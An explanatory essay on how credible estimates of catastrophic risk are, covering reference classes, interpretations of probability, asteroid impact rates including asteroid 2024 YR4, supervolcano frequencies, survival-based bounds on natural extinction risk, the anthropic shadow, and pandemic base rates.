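# How credible are estimates of catastrophic risk, with and without historical base rates and known mechanisms?

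## What an estimate of catastrophe rests on

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious harm worldwide, but there is no single threshold for how much harm counts. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites one proposal that sets it at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation sets it at a tenth of the world's population, which is about 80 times as many people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. The usual candidates include asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and advanced AI, and researchers have tried to estimate the likelihood of most of them. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 such claims about 13 kinds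 of hazard.

Some of these numbers come from counting past eruptions, and others from a physical calculation, a chain of argument or a poll of experts. They look alike because they are all written as a percentage or a "1 in so many".

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguish hazard from risk. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small on the Queen Elizabeth. They analyse a risk by asking what can happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Most arguments about catastrophe concern the second question, but an estimate can also fail at the first, because any list of scenarios is finite. Critics of an American study of reactor safety said they were worried about the accidents nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability too, starting from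 the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This works tolerably for a technology with years of operation behind it, but the absence of past accidents is very weak evidence about a technology that does not exist yet.

### Records, mechanisms and the reference class problem

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened, per year or per trial. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, puts the rate of supereruptions, the largest class of volcanic eruption, at 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about one every 15,000 years. A mechanism is a causal process by which a hazard does its harm, and which scientists know well enough to check. A pathway is any sequence of steps from the present to a catastrophe, whether or not anyone understands each step.

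Records of rare events are short. A short record is a poor guide when harm follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the few largest events account for much of the total, because averages from periods without a large event are misleading. Analysts sometimes add near misses to the record. These are incidents that went part of the way to a catastrophe, and deciding how far each one went requires judgment.

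A base rate comes from a reference class, the set of past cases that the analyst chose to count. Any single event belongs to many classes with different rates, which is known as the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a man who wants to know his chance of living to 80. He belongs to the classes of males, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname, and the survival rate presumably differs from class to class.

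Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, use a rodeo. A thousand people attend and only ten pay. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts in the crowd paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a former Boy Scout and a Canadian, the only person there who is both. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if he counts as a spectator, 10% if he counts as a scout and 33% if he counts as a Canadian. (Strictly, these counts settle the matter: nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers where only ten people paid, so the man in both groups must have paid. With eleven payers in the crowd the puzzle stands.)

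Nuclear war, like Alfred, could be placed in several classes: all wars, all wars between great powers, all crises between nuclear-armed states, or all years since 1945. The rate in the last class is zero. Narrowing the class to solve this problem soon leaves no cases. Roth and Tolbert note that a life insurer who insists that everyone in the class match the customer in every respect will find the class empty.

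Redefining probability does not help with the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects many people besides those who equate probability with frequency. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) makes the related point that people who treat a probability as a personal degree of belief still need to know which objective facts should constrain it.

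Disagreements between models are easier to resolve when there are many predictions to check. Suppose two statistical models make predictions about thousands of hospital patients and disagree about many of them. The patients they disagree about form a reference class, and Roth and Tolbert show that outcomes in that class will count against at least one of the models, which its makers can then correct. Nobody can do this with a one-off event. A theory of how the world works may favour one reference class over another, but the theory also needs checking against data.

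### What a probability can be

In the simplest sense, a probability is a frequency, the share of repeated trials in which something happens. This fails as a complete definition for events that happen only once. On a strict count, a coin tossed once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias.

A probability can also be a property of a causal model. An engineer can estimate how likely a bridge is to fail without a record of similar bridges failing. She describes how strength and load vary and computes how often the load would exceed the strength. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give an example in which strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, and both follow a normal distribution. The safety margin then averages 30, with a standard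 deviation of √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8. The bridge fails if the margin drops below zero, which is nearly 2.8 standard deviations below the average and has a probability of 0.27%. Fault trees, diagrams that break a failure into the combinations of smaller failures that cause it, work on the same principle. The 0.27% does not include model uncertainty, the chance that the theory, model or calculation is itself wrong.

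Lastly, a probability can be a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick define this with a lottery basket of thoroughly mixed coupons, numbered 1 to 1,000, from which you draw one blindfolded. A probability of 0.632 is how confident you are of drawing number 632 or lower. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 chance of winning tomorrow is claiming the same confidence. The definition does not depend on a history of identical races, so it also applies to events that have never happened.

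This reading, usually called Bayesian, dominates the study of existential risk, according to Beard and colleagues, while frequencies are more common in public health. A Bayesian starts from a prior, a probability assigned before looking at the evidence, and revises it by a fixed rule, Bayes' theorem. Plenty of data will largely correct a poor prior, but when there is almost none, the result depends mostly on the prior.

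### Chance, ignorance and confidence

Engineers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation, such as the gusts that will strike a building next winter. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how strong the building is. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) represent chance variation with frequencies and lack of knowledge with degrees of belief.

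By that test, the boundary shifts as science advances. A large asteroid strike once looked like pure chance. Astronomers have since worked out the paths of about 95% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a resulting estimate of a 1 in 120,000 chance that an asteroid that size will hit Earth in the coming century.

A result that looks precise can be very uncertain if its inputs are poorly known. If the engineer knows only that the mean strength of her bridge is between 45 and 55, the same formula gives a failure probability anywhere from 0.06% to 1%. For this reason, Li and colleagues want analysts to keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate and to report a range in such cases.

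Likelihood is how probable someone judges an event to be, and confidence is how good the evidence for that judgement is. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 might rest on a thousand trials with one failure, or on a guess. Even the thousand trials leave a wide standard 95% interval, from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. If the next trial fails, someone relying on the thousand trials would raise their estimate from 0.1% to about 0.2%. Someone whose guess deserved only as much weight as ten trials should, by Bayes' theorem, raise theirs to about 9%.

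Willis and colleagues report likelihood and quality of evidence separately for each hazard. They call the likelihood of catastrophe from AI "deeply uncertain", which means that experts cannot agree on the right model or on any precise probability, so there is no agreed estimate to have high or low confidence in.

Estimates made with the same method can also differ widely. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic, one by Lipsitch and Inglesby and the other by Fouchier. Both used the same deliberately simple model, which combines the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance of a biosecurity failure, but their results differ by a factor of more than ten million.

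### From a year to a century

Some studies quote risk per year and others per century. If p is the chance of an event in one year, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through a hundred such years is (1 − p)^100. The chance of at least one event in the century is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^100

An annual risk of 0.1% becomes about 9.5% over a century. The supereruption rate of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year becomes about 0.67%, or 1 in 150. Multiplying the annual risk by a hundred gives nearly the same result for risks this small, but it overstates larger ones. A risk of 1% a year comes to 63% over a century, while multiplying would give 100%.

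The formula assumes a constant rate and independent years. Volcanic eruptions probably come close enough to meeting these assumptions. Nuclear war does not, because human decisions drive the risk and, as Willis and colleagues observe, the risk can change rapidly. One crisis may also make the next more likely, or less likely if it frightens leaders into caution.

Uncertainty about the annual rate causes a subtler error. An analyst might think there is a 10% chance that a hazard has a 1% chance of striking each year, and a 90% chance that it cannot strike at all. Her average annual risk is 0.1%, which the formula would convert to 9.5% over a century. But a 1% annual risk gives 63% over a century, so her actual century risk is a tenth of that, about 6.3%. The formula gives too high a figure because it treats the years as independent, whereas for her each year without a strike is slight evidence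 that the hazard is harmless.

### Record against mechanism

Sorting hazards by whether they have a historical record and whether their mechanism is known roughly shows what evidence each estimate can draw on.

| | Mechanism | No agreed mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Asteroids; natural pandemics; supervolcanoes (disputed) | None of the six |
| No record | Full-scale nuclear war (disputed); collider accidents (disputed) | Loosely specified AI takeover |

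Asteroids have the firmest place because there is a geological record of impacts, telescopes can find the objects, and the main dispute is over how many people would survive the largest impacts. Natural pandemics have a long history and a familiar biology, although ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for one to be the main cause of human extinction. Supervolcanoes have erupted, but their worldwide effects remain poorly understood, and anyone who considers that gap decisive would move them one cell to the right. Full-scale nuclear war has never happened. The direct effects of the weapons are well understood, but climate modellers disagree about how much soot burning cities would send up, and therefore about how many people would starve. There is no record of a collider accident, in which a particle physics experiment sets off a runaway process, and it is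 debatable whether a process that exists only in theory counts as a mechanism. AI takeover, loosely the loss of control over a system that plans better than people do, has a pathway but no agreed mechanism.

People disagree less about that last placement than about what to conclude from it. Willis and colleagues find little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling on AI risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that many leading technologists signed a 2023 open letter ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, but that many research leaders consider such an outcome highly unlikely.

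The top right cell need not stay empty. Plague belonged there for centuries, before anyone knew about bacteria.

### What "credible" can mean

Calling an estimate credible may mean that good evidence supports it, that it is likely to prove calibrated, or just that people believe it. Estimates are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about a tenth of the events that a calibrated forecaster rates at 10% occur.

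Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, can be well calibrated even on matters where they could offer little documented evidence for their estimates. It is hard to know whether that skill carries over to questions that span a century. Beard and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions do not allow experimental verification, "at least not more than once". If humanity went extinct, no one would be left to check the forecasts.

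How readily people believe an estimate depends only loosely on how well it is supported. Beard and colleagues rate methods for rigour separately from their credibility with scientists and the public, and they criticise researchers on existential risk for continuing to cite poorly made estimates when sounder ones exist. Many volcanologists consider one much-cited figure for supervolcanic eruptions pessimistic. By contrast, when the cryptographer Martin Hellman estimated the chance that a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 would lead to nuclear war, he openly chose his evidence to avoid appearing "alarmist", by Beard and colleagues' account. That may have made his figure easier to believe but less well supported.

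## Physical records: asteroids, supervolcanoes and the survival of our species

Asteroid impacts, the natural hazard with the best evidence, show how researchers turn a physical record into a probability.

### Craters and telescopes

Geologists have confirmed roughly 200 impact craters on Earth, but erosion, sediment and the movement of the continents have erased most of the others. Lunar craters last for billions of years, so researchers count the craters on part of the Moon's surface, date that surface from rock samples, and calculate how many craters above a given size form per square kilometre per billion years. To convert that into a rate for Earth, they need the size of the body that made each crater and the ratio of impacts on Earth to impacts on the Moon. In *NEOMOD 3*, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024) use rules by which an asteroid 1 kilometre wide makes a lunar crater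 about 20 kilometres wide, and they use a ratio of 20 impacts on Earth to each impact on the Moon.

Lunar crater counts have weaknesses for both small and large craters. Many craters under a kilometre wide come from debris from larger impacts. Craters over 10 kilometres wide are too scarce on young surfaces to count, so researchers rely on old surfaces, which a different population of asteroids may have struck.

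The other approach is to count the asteroids themselves. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them within 1.3 times Earth's distance from the Sun. Nesvorný and colleagues started with more than 15,000 that the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona detected between 2013 and 2022. To estimate how many the survey had missed, they simulated many objects on every type of orbit and calculated what share the telescopes would have seen. If the survey detects one in ten objects of some type, each detection represents ten objects of that type.

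Visible-light telescopes measure brightness, and a large dark asteroid can look as bright as a small pale one. In one example in *NEOMOD 3*, dark objects make up 25% of asteroids above a given size but only 2.5% of those above a given brightness. *NEOMOD 3* corrects for this with data from WISE, an infrared space telescope that detects the heat of dark objects and had measured 428 near-Earth objects.

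They calculated the impact rate by multiplying the number of objects by the chance that a typical one hits Earth, which is about 2 in a billion a year for an object a kilometre wide. The ranges below cover three versions of their model.

| Diameter above | Estimated number of objects | Average time between impacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 780–890 | 570,000–660,000 years |
| 300 m | 6,600–8,200 | 55,000–69,000 years |
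| 140 m | 18,000–22,000 | 19,000–24,000 years |
| 100 m | 27,000–34,000 | 12,000–15,000 years |
| 30 m | 310,000–430,000 | 860–1,200 years |

The number of objects wider than D is roughly proportional to D^−β, where β varies between about 1.5 and 2.8 depending on the size range. Halving the diameter therefore multiplies the number by between three and seven. Impact energy grows with the cube of the diameter, faster than the number of objects falls, so the distribution of impact energy has a heavy tail in which rare large impacts deliver most of the total.

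Independent estimates of how often asteroids hit Earth agree fairly well. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) simulated five million objects, of which three hit Earth, and estimated that an object over 140 metres wide hits about every 11,000 years. That is roughly half the interval in the table, but with only three hits, chance has a large effect on the result. Two hits would have given 17,000 years and four about 8,000. The same study found that estimates for this size have stayed broadly similar since the astronomer Ernst Öpik made one in 1958. Estimates for small objects disagree more. Nesvorný and colleagues expect an object over 10 metres wide to hit every 40 years or so, while observed fireballs suggest one every 10 years, a gap they call a problem.

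### From an average rate to a list of objects

Astronomers can judge how complete a survey is from how often it detects objects already in the catalogue, a method that *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016) describes. If almost every large object a telescope detects is already known, few remain to be found. Astronomers have now found about 95% of asteroids wider than a kilometre, as ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, but only around 46% of those over 140 metres, as *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* estimates.

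The 95% figure is uncertain because nobody knows the total exactly. A 2011 analysis of the WISE data estimated that there were 981 ± 19 kilometre-sized objects, while *NEOMOD 3* estimates 830 ± 60. These ranges do not overlap, so at least one was too narrow. Astronomers also keep revising the brightness of known objects, and in five months those revisions removed 49 objects from the group usually taken to be a kilometre or wider.

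Once astronomers find an asteroid, they can calculate its path instead of relying on the average impact rate. At one impact every 640,000 years, the chance of a kilometre-sized object hitting Earth in a given century is about 1 in 6,400. Astronomers have calculated the paths of the known objects for roughly the next hundred years and found none that size on course for Earth. If 95% are known, only the other 5% still contribute to the risk, which lowers it to about 1 in 128,000, close to the 1 in 120,000 that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites.

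The calculation assumes that the missing 5% are about as likely to hit Earth as the rest. It also leaves out comets that arrive from the outer solar system on orbits that take thousands of years, which a catalogue of near-Earth objects cannot cover. The calculation only holds for a limited time, because small errors in the estimated orbits grow. For a century in the distant future, the average rate is still the best estimate available.

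### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that had passed Earth two days earlier. An asteroid that size could devastate a city but not cause a global catastrophe. The case is useful because astronomers published changing estimates of the probability that it would hit Earth for two months, and whether it will is now known. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) compiles NASA's account.

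To calculate an orbit, astronomers measure an asteroid's position against the stars on many nights. Every measurement has some error, so many orbits fit the data. The impact probability is the share of those orbits that hit Earth, with better-fitting orbits counting for more. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the European Space Agency (ESA) and an Italian service called NEODyS each calculate it separately.

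The NASA, ESA and Italian centres first estimated a chance of about 0.05% that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate passed 1% on 27 January 2025 and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Two days later it was below 1%, and by 24 February it was 0.004%. The centres used the same observations but weighted them differently, so their estimates did not agree exactly. ESA's peaked at 2.8% and the Italian centre's at 2.3%, and for a time in January the lowest of the three was about half the highest.

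A simplified example shows why the probability rose. Suppose that on the day it passes, the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along a line 1.28 million kilometres long. Earth is about 12,800 kilometres wide and lies somewhere on the line, so the chance of a hit is 1%. New observations then shorten the line to 425,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the chance is 3%. Further observations shorten the line again, and Earth is no longer on it, so the chance falls to almost nothing. The asteroid's course stays the same throughout. heise online's *Impact risk just over 3 percent* gave this explanation while the probability was still near its peak.

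By then the asteroid was fading from view, and it could still hit the Moon. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the numbers needed to recalculate the chance of impact. Along one axis, the best estimate of the asteroid's position was −269,000 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 23,000. Positions between −260,500 and −257,870 kilometres meant a lunar impact. Assuming a normal distribution, the chance of impact was 4.2%, close to the official 4.3%. If new data had halved the standard deviation without changing the best estimate, the chance would have risen to 6.3%.

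The James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026, when it was far too faint for telescopes on the ground to see. The new estimate was −280,610 kilometres with a standard deviation of 720, which puts the Moon 28 standard deviations away. The asteroid will miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 kilometres, and de Wit and colleagues ruled out any impact on Earth in the next hundred years. Webb found the asteroid half a standard deviation from the position predicted from its 2025 orbit, so the earlier error margins were about right.

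### Why the probability should rise and then fall

The possible future values of a sound probability must average out to its present value. If astronomers who put an asteroid's chance of impact at 1% expected new observations to raise that figure on average, they should already be quoting a higher one. An asteroid at 1% can therefore reach 3% at most a third of the time. Of every hundred asteroids that do reach 3%, about three should go on to hit Earth. The other 97 will follow the same pattern as 2024 YR4, whose estimated chance of impact rose and then collapsed.

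Davide Farnocchia, who calculated the orbit at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, expected the climb. Around the middle of January he put the chance that the probability would pass 1% at 70%. (This looks a little high. NASA's figure on 21 January was 0.55%, and an asteroid at 0.55% should reach 1% at most 55% of the time. Either the probability was higher when he made the forecast, or the forecast overshot.)

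There are too few cases to test whether these probabilities are calibrated. Only one other asteroid, Apophis, has caused as much concern in the past 25 years. Its estimated chance of impact peaked at 2.7% in 2004, and it will also miss. If both peak figures were right, there was a 94% chance that neither asteroid would hit, so two misses provide very little evidence about calibration. Confidence in the method comes mainly from the laws of motion and from the many asteroids that appear where astronomers predicted.

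The average impact rate can still help check how often such alarms should occur. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, estimated that objects of this size hit Earth about once every 5,000 years on average. If one in a hundred asteroids that reach a 1% impact probability is a real impactor, an alarm at that level should occur about once every 50 years. New telescopes will find many more small asteroids, so alarms at every level should become more common even though the danger will not have increased.

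Astronomers communicate these risks with the Torino scale, which Richard Binzel devised. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do. A few asteroids a year reach level 1 and soon drop back to 0. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. A single number is easy to report, but readers can't tell from it how much of the rating comes from likelihood and how much from severity.

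Crossing the 1% threshold also triggers official action. An international network of observatories notified the United Nations, for the first time outside an exercise. A separate group of space agencies postponed planning a mission to deflect the asteroid until the observing season ended in April or May, because a few more months of data would probably settle the matter and waiting would do little harm.

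Borzych judges that most of the press coverage was factual. ESA had advised its partners to mention that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of no impact. One newspaper redrew a map of the possible impact zone to include countries that were not on the original, and smaller papers copied the mistake. NASA was reviewing an episode it had helped to manage, but the review gives specific examples.

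Some journalists treated the falling probability as a correction. After NASA and ESA ruled out a lunar impact, Feller (2026), in *NASA rules out chance of lunar asteroid impact in 2032*, wrote that NASA had "walked back a prediction", but NASA had given a 4.3% chance of impact, so it had expected a miss. Discover Magazine's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032* called the changing estimates a roller coaster, but it also quoted Bruce Betts of the Planetary Society, who explained in January 2025 that the odds often go up before they drop to zero. Old estimates also stay in circulation. On 28 September 2026, more than six months after the lunar impact was ruled out, a Bangladeshi news site published *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit the moon* (2026).

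### Supervolcanoes

A supereruption throws out at least a trillion tonnes of rock and ash. Geologists identify past supereruptions from their deposits, but there is no equivalent of the asteroid catalogue for volcanoes. Monitoring may give warning that a particular volcano is becoming restless, but no calculation shows which volcano will produce a supereruption in the next century, so the risk estimate has to be based on the average rate of past supereruptions.

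Estimates of the average time between supereruptions have changed a great deal. Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer (2004), in *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth*, identified 42 supereruptions in the past 36 million years. Their results imply one every 45,000 to 714,000 years. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude–frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, estimated one every 17,000 years, with a 95% interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years, which barely overlaps the earlier range.

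The change came mostly from a different treatment of gaps in the record. Old deposits erode, or end up under the sea or beneath younger rock, so a simple count misses more eruptions the further back it goes. Rougier and colleagues corrected for this under-recording. They also allowed for the rounding of published eruption sizes, because an eruption listed as just above the size cut-off may have been slightly below it. Willis and colleagues used a rate of one every 15,000 years, which is in line with the newer estimate.

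Over a century, the 2018 interval corresponds to a risk between 0.2% and 1.9%, with a best estimate of 0.6%. Astronomers narrowed the risk from 2024 YR4 by continuing to observe it, but there is no single object to observe for supereruptions. The time since the last supereruption does not narrow the interval much either. The last well-established one, at Taupō in New Zealand, was about 25,500 years ago. If supereruptions occur at random every 17,000 years on average, there is a 22% chance of a gap at least that long. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the estimated rate is too high, and it does not suggest that an eruption is overdue.

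A shorter interval between supereruptions also means that any one of them is less likely to cause human extinction, because our species has survived more of them. At one every 17,000 years, there would have been about twelve in the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If each had had an 18% chance of wiping out the species, the chance of surviving all twelve would have been only 9%. A single supereruption could still kill a great many people.

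### What our survival says about natural risks

The same reasoning works for all natural hazards together, including any that scientists have not thought of. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how high the total natural risk could be, given that our species has lasted at least 200,000 years.

At an annual extinction risk of μ, the chance of surviving T years follows the same formula as survival over a century, with T in place of 100:

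(1 − μ)^T ≈ e^(−μT)

A high μ makes a long history of survival very unlikely. To find the value of μ at which that history would have had only a probability ε, solve for μ:

μ = ln(1/ε) / T

If the annual risk of natural extinction were about 1 in 87,000, our species would have had a 10% chance of surviving for 200,000 years. At about 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, which is a little over 0.1% per century. They also tried the 2 million years for which the genus *Homo* has existed, which lowers the likely limit to about 1 in 870,000 a year.

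These are upper limits, and the true risk may be far lower. The 10% is the chance of surviving this long if the risk were at the limit, not the chance that the risk exceeds it. The two are equal for someone who initially considered all values of μ equally likely. Someone who already had good reason to expect a low risk would get a smaller probability that it exceeds the limit.

The choice of T matters more than the choice of statistics. Counting the whole genus makes the bound ten times tighter, but it assumes that the survival of *Homo erectus* is evidence about the survival of modern humans. The formula also assumes a constant extinction rate, but eight billion people spread over every continent are harder to wipe out than a few hundred thousand were, even if they depend more on trade and electricity. The bound covers only extinction, so the same record would be consistent with many disasters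 that killed most people alive at the time.

The bound does not apply to dangers that our ancestors never faced. Humans have lived with nuclear weapons for only about eight decades, far too short to rule out a high risk in this way.

### The anthropic shadow

One objection to using survival as evidence at all is that anyone who looks back will find an unbroken record, whatever the risk was, because nobody would be here if the species had died out. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate how often the worst catastrophes happen. They call the hidden part of the record the anthropic shadow.

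A small model shows the effect. Suppose a type of catastrophe has a probability p of happening in some period, and humanity survives it with probability s. Among the histories that still have people in them, the share that contain the catastrophe is

ps / (ps + 1 − p)

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening and people have a 10% chance of surviving it, it appears in only about 9% of the histories in which people survive. Survivors who estimate its probability from their own past will therefore tend to underestimate it. This distortion, called the anthropic shadow, almost disappears for events that people nearly always survive. Humanity's long survival suggests that supereruptions rarely kill everyone, so the distortion should be small for them.

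Lunar craters provide a check on Earth's asteroid impact record, because they record the same bombardment without depending on anyone's survival. Telescope surveys provide another by counting the asteroids that exist today. *NEOMOD 3*, which starts from the telescope counts, predicts a lunar cratering rate roughly midway between two standard estimates based on the craters themselves. Even if survivorship bias (the "anthropic shadow") had badly distorted the impact record on Earth, these two sources would still give the right rate.

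Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, found another way round the problem for catastrophes that would destroy whole planets. If such events were common throughout the universe, most observers would live early in its history, before much had been destroyed. Earth formed fairly late compared with other planets of its kind, which would be a surprising position for an observer in a universe like that. From this they infer, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes strike less than once in a billion years. The argument depends on estimates of when planets formed, and it does not cover an event that kills every human but leaves the planet habitable. (Its use in the debate over particle colliders belongs to the physics of those machines.)

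*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that there is no bias to correct. The dispute depends on whether our own survival counts as evidence. In the small model, s (the chance of surviving a catastrophe) stays at 10%, and p (the chance of a catastrophe) is either 50% or 5%. The chance of a record with no catastrophe is 50% if p is 50%, and 95% if p is 5%, so such a record favours the lower risk by almost two to one. Someone who takes survival for granted considers only the histories in which people survive. The share of those with no catastrophe is 91% if p is 50% and 99.5% if p is 5%, so the record favours the lower risk only slightly. But survival itself was much more likely under the lower risk, at 95.5% against 55%, and counting that as evidence restores the original ratio of almost two to one.

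On this view, the anthropic shadow appears only when people leave out part of what they know. The philosopher John Leslie illustrates the point with a story in which fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they had missed on purpose.

A defender of the shadow can reply that the prisoner existed before the shots were fired and could wonder what would happen. People alive today were never in that position, because if humanity had died out 100,000 years ago they would not have been born. Whether this difference matters is disputed in philosophy, and no new fossil or crater will settle it. The objection does seem weaker to me than the arithmetic, since the

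 prisoner's daughter, born a year after the volley, could draw the same conclusion as her father, and she would never have existed if the marksmen had hit.

To test their bound further, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled several ways in which the existence of observers might depend on past survival, and found that the bound was unlikely to change much. They also compared it with the fossil record of other species. Mammal species typically last around a million years, and the extinction rates of mammals and of earlier human species are consistent with the bound. Those species could have died out without preventing anyone from studying them now, so their record is largely free of the anthropic shadow. The exception is catastrophes that would have killed all of them and our ancestors too. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit applies to the most extreme of these, the destruction of the planet.

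## The history of disease: what past pandemics say about worse ones

Infectious disease has killed far more people in recorded history than asteroids or volcanoes, so researchers have many more cases to count. To get a base rate for pandemics, they list past epidemics, estimate how many people each one killed, and work out how often the toll passed a given threshold. Astronomers can check Earth's crater record against the Moon's, but historians have no equivalent check on the death toll of the Black Death.

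### The list of past epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, compiled 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The death estimates in their sources vary most for the largest epidemics. They range from 25 million to 100 million for the sixth-century Plague of Justinian, and from 17 million to 100 million for the 1918 influenza, even though public records were kept by then.

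Small epidemics are missing from the early part of the list, presumably because chroniclers recorded only the disasters. The list has eleven entries for the nineteen centuries before 1485 and about as many for 2008 to 2020. The missing entries make the typical ancient epidemic look deadlier than it was, and make it look as if epidemics suddenly became common.

The world has also changed since most of these people died. The Black Death killed about 35% of everyone alive, by Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate, and the same share of today's population would be 2.7 billion people. This rescaling accounts for population growth but not for medical progress, such as the antibiotics doctors now use to treat plague. It also doesn't account for air travel, which can make a pandemic worse by spreading disease faster. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*,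 Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues describe how one person with SARS, a severe respiratory disease, infected ten others at a Hong Kong hotel in 2003. Six of the ten took international flights, and within days there were outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto.

An analyst can avoid some of these problems by counting only recent pandemics, but then there are few left. Asterisk's *What Comes After COVID* uses a recent, globalised period as its reference class and adds "near-pandemics", dangerous new pathogens that died out before spreading widely, to enlarge the sample. The article admits that this choice is somewhat subjective. Near-pandemics help analysts estimate how often new diseases appear, but they don't show how many people would have died if the outbreaks had continued.

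### How often to expect another 1918

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) tried to account for the changes in population and medicine. They measured each epidemic by its intensity, the number of deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's length in years. They began in 1600, when public records started to improve, and stopped in 1945, because vaccines and drugs cut short many later epidemics. That left 395 epidemics, of which 182 had a known death toll.

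They then fitted a curve to the intensities. They assumed that its shape had stayed the same for four centuries and that only the number of new epidemics per year could vary between 20-year periods. On their curve, about 0.35% of epidemics reach the intensity of the 1918 pandemic, 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year, so the annual chance of such an event depends on how many epidemics start. That chance was 1 in 91 at the time of the 1918 pandemic, corresponding to about three new epidemics a year, and 1 in 400 in 2000–2019, corresponding to fewer than one. An annual chance of 1 in 400 is about 22% over a century.

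The 95% interval on that estimate, 332 to 489 years between events, looks narrow for such a patchy record. Marani and colleagues produced it by randomly changing each historical figure by up to 50% and repeating the calculation. So the interval accounts for errors in the individual figures, but not for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape or that modern epidemics follow a different curve.

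By reported deaths, COVID-19 killed about 0.33 people per thousand per year in its first 72 weeks. Marani and colleagues expect an event of at least that intensity every 59 years, which by their formula means an 82% chance of one in a lifetime of 100 years. They also give a 38% lifetime chance of a pandemic "similar to COVID-19", but that figure is for a COVID-19 that no government had tried to slow, which they assume would have killed eight times as many people.

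Madhav and colleagues use a method that insurers apply to hurricanes and earthquakes. They simulate the next year 100,000 times, rather than fitting a curve to past epidemics. They draw each outbreak's properties at random from ranges based on historical and biological data, then simulate its spread through a model of the world that includes travel patterns, health systems and countermeasures. They estimate a 4.2% chance per year of a respiratory pandemic that kills at least 10 million people, and a 0.6% chance of one that kills at least 100 million.

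The two methods give fairly similar estimates for an event like the 1918 pandemic. A three-year pandemic of that intensity would kill about 130 million people today. The simulations produce a toll that high once every 200 to 330 years, compared with Marani and colleagues' estimate of once every 400 years. Both methods start from much the same historical data, so errors in that data could affect both estimates.

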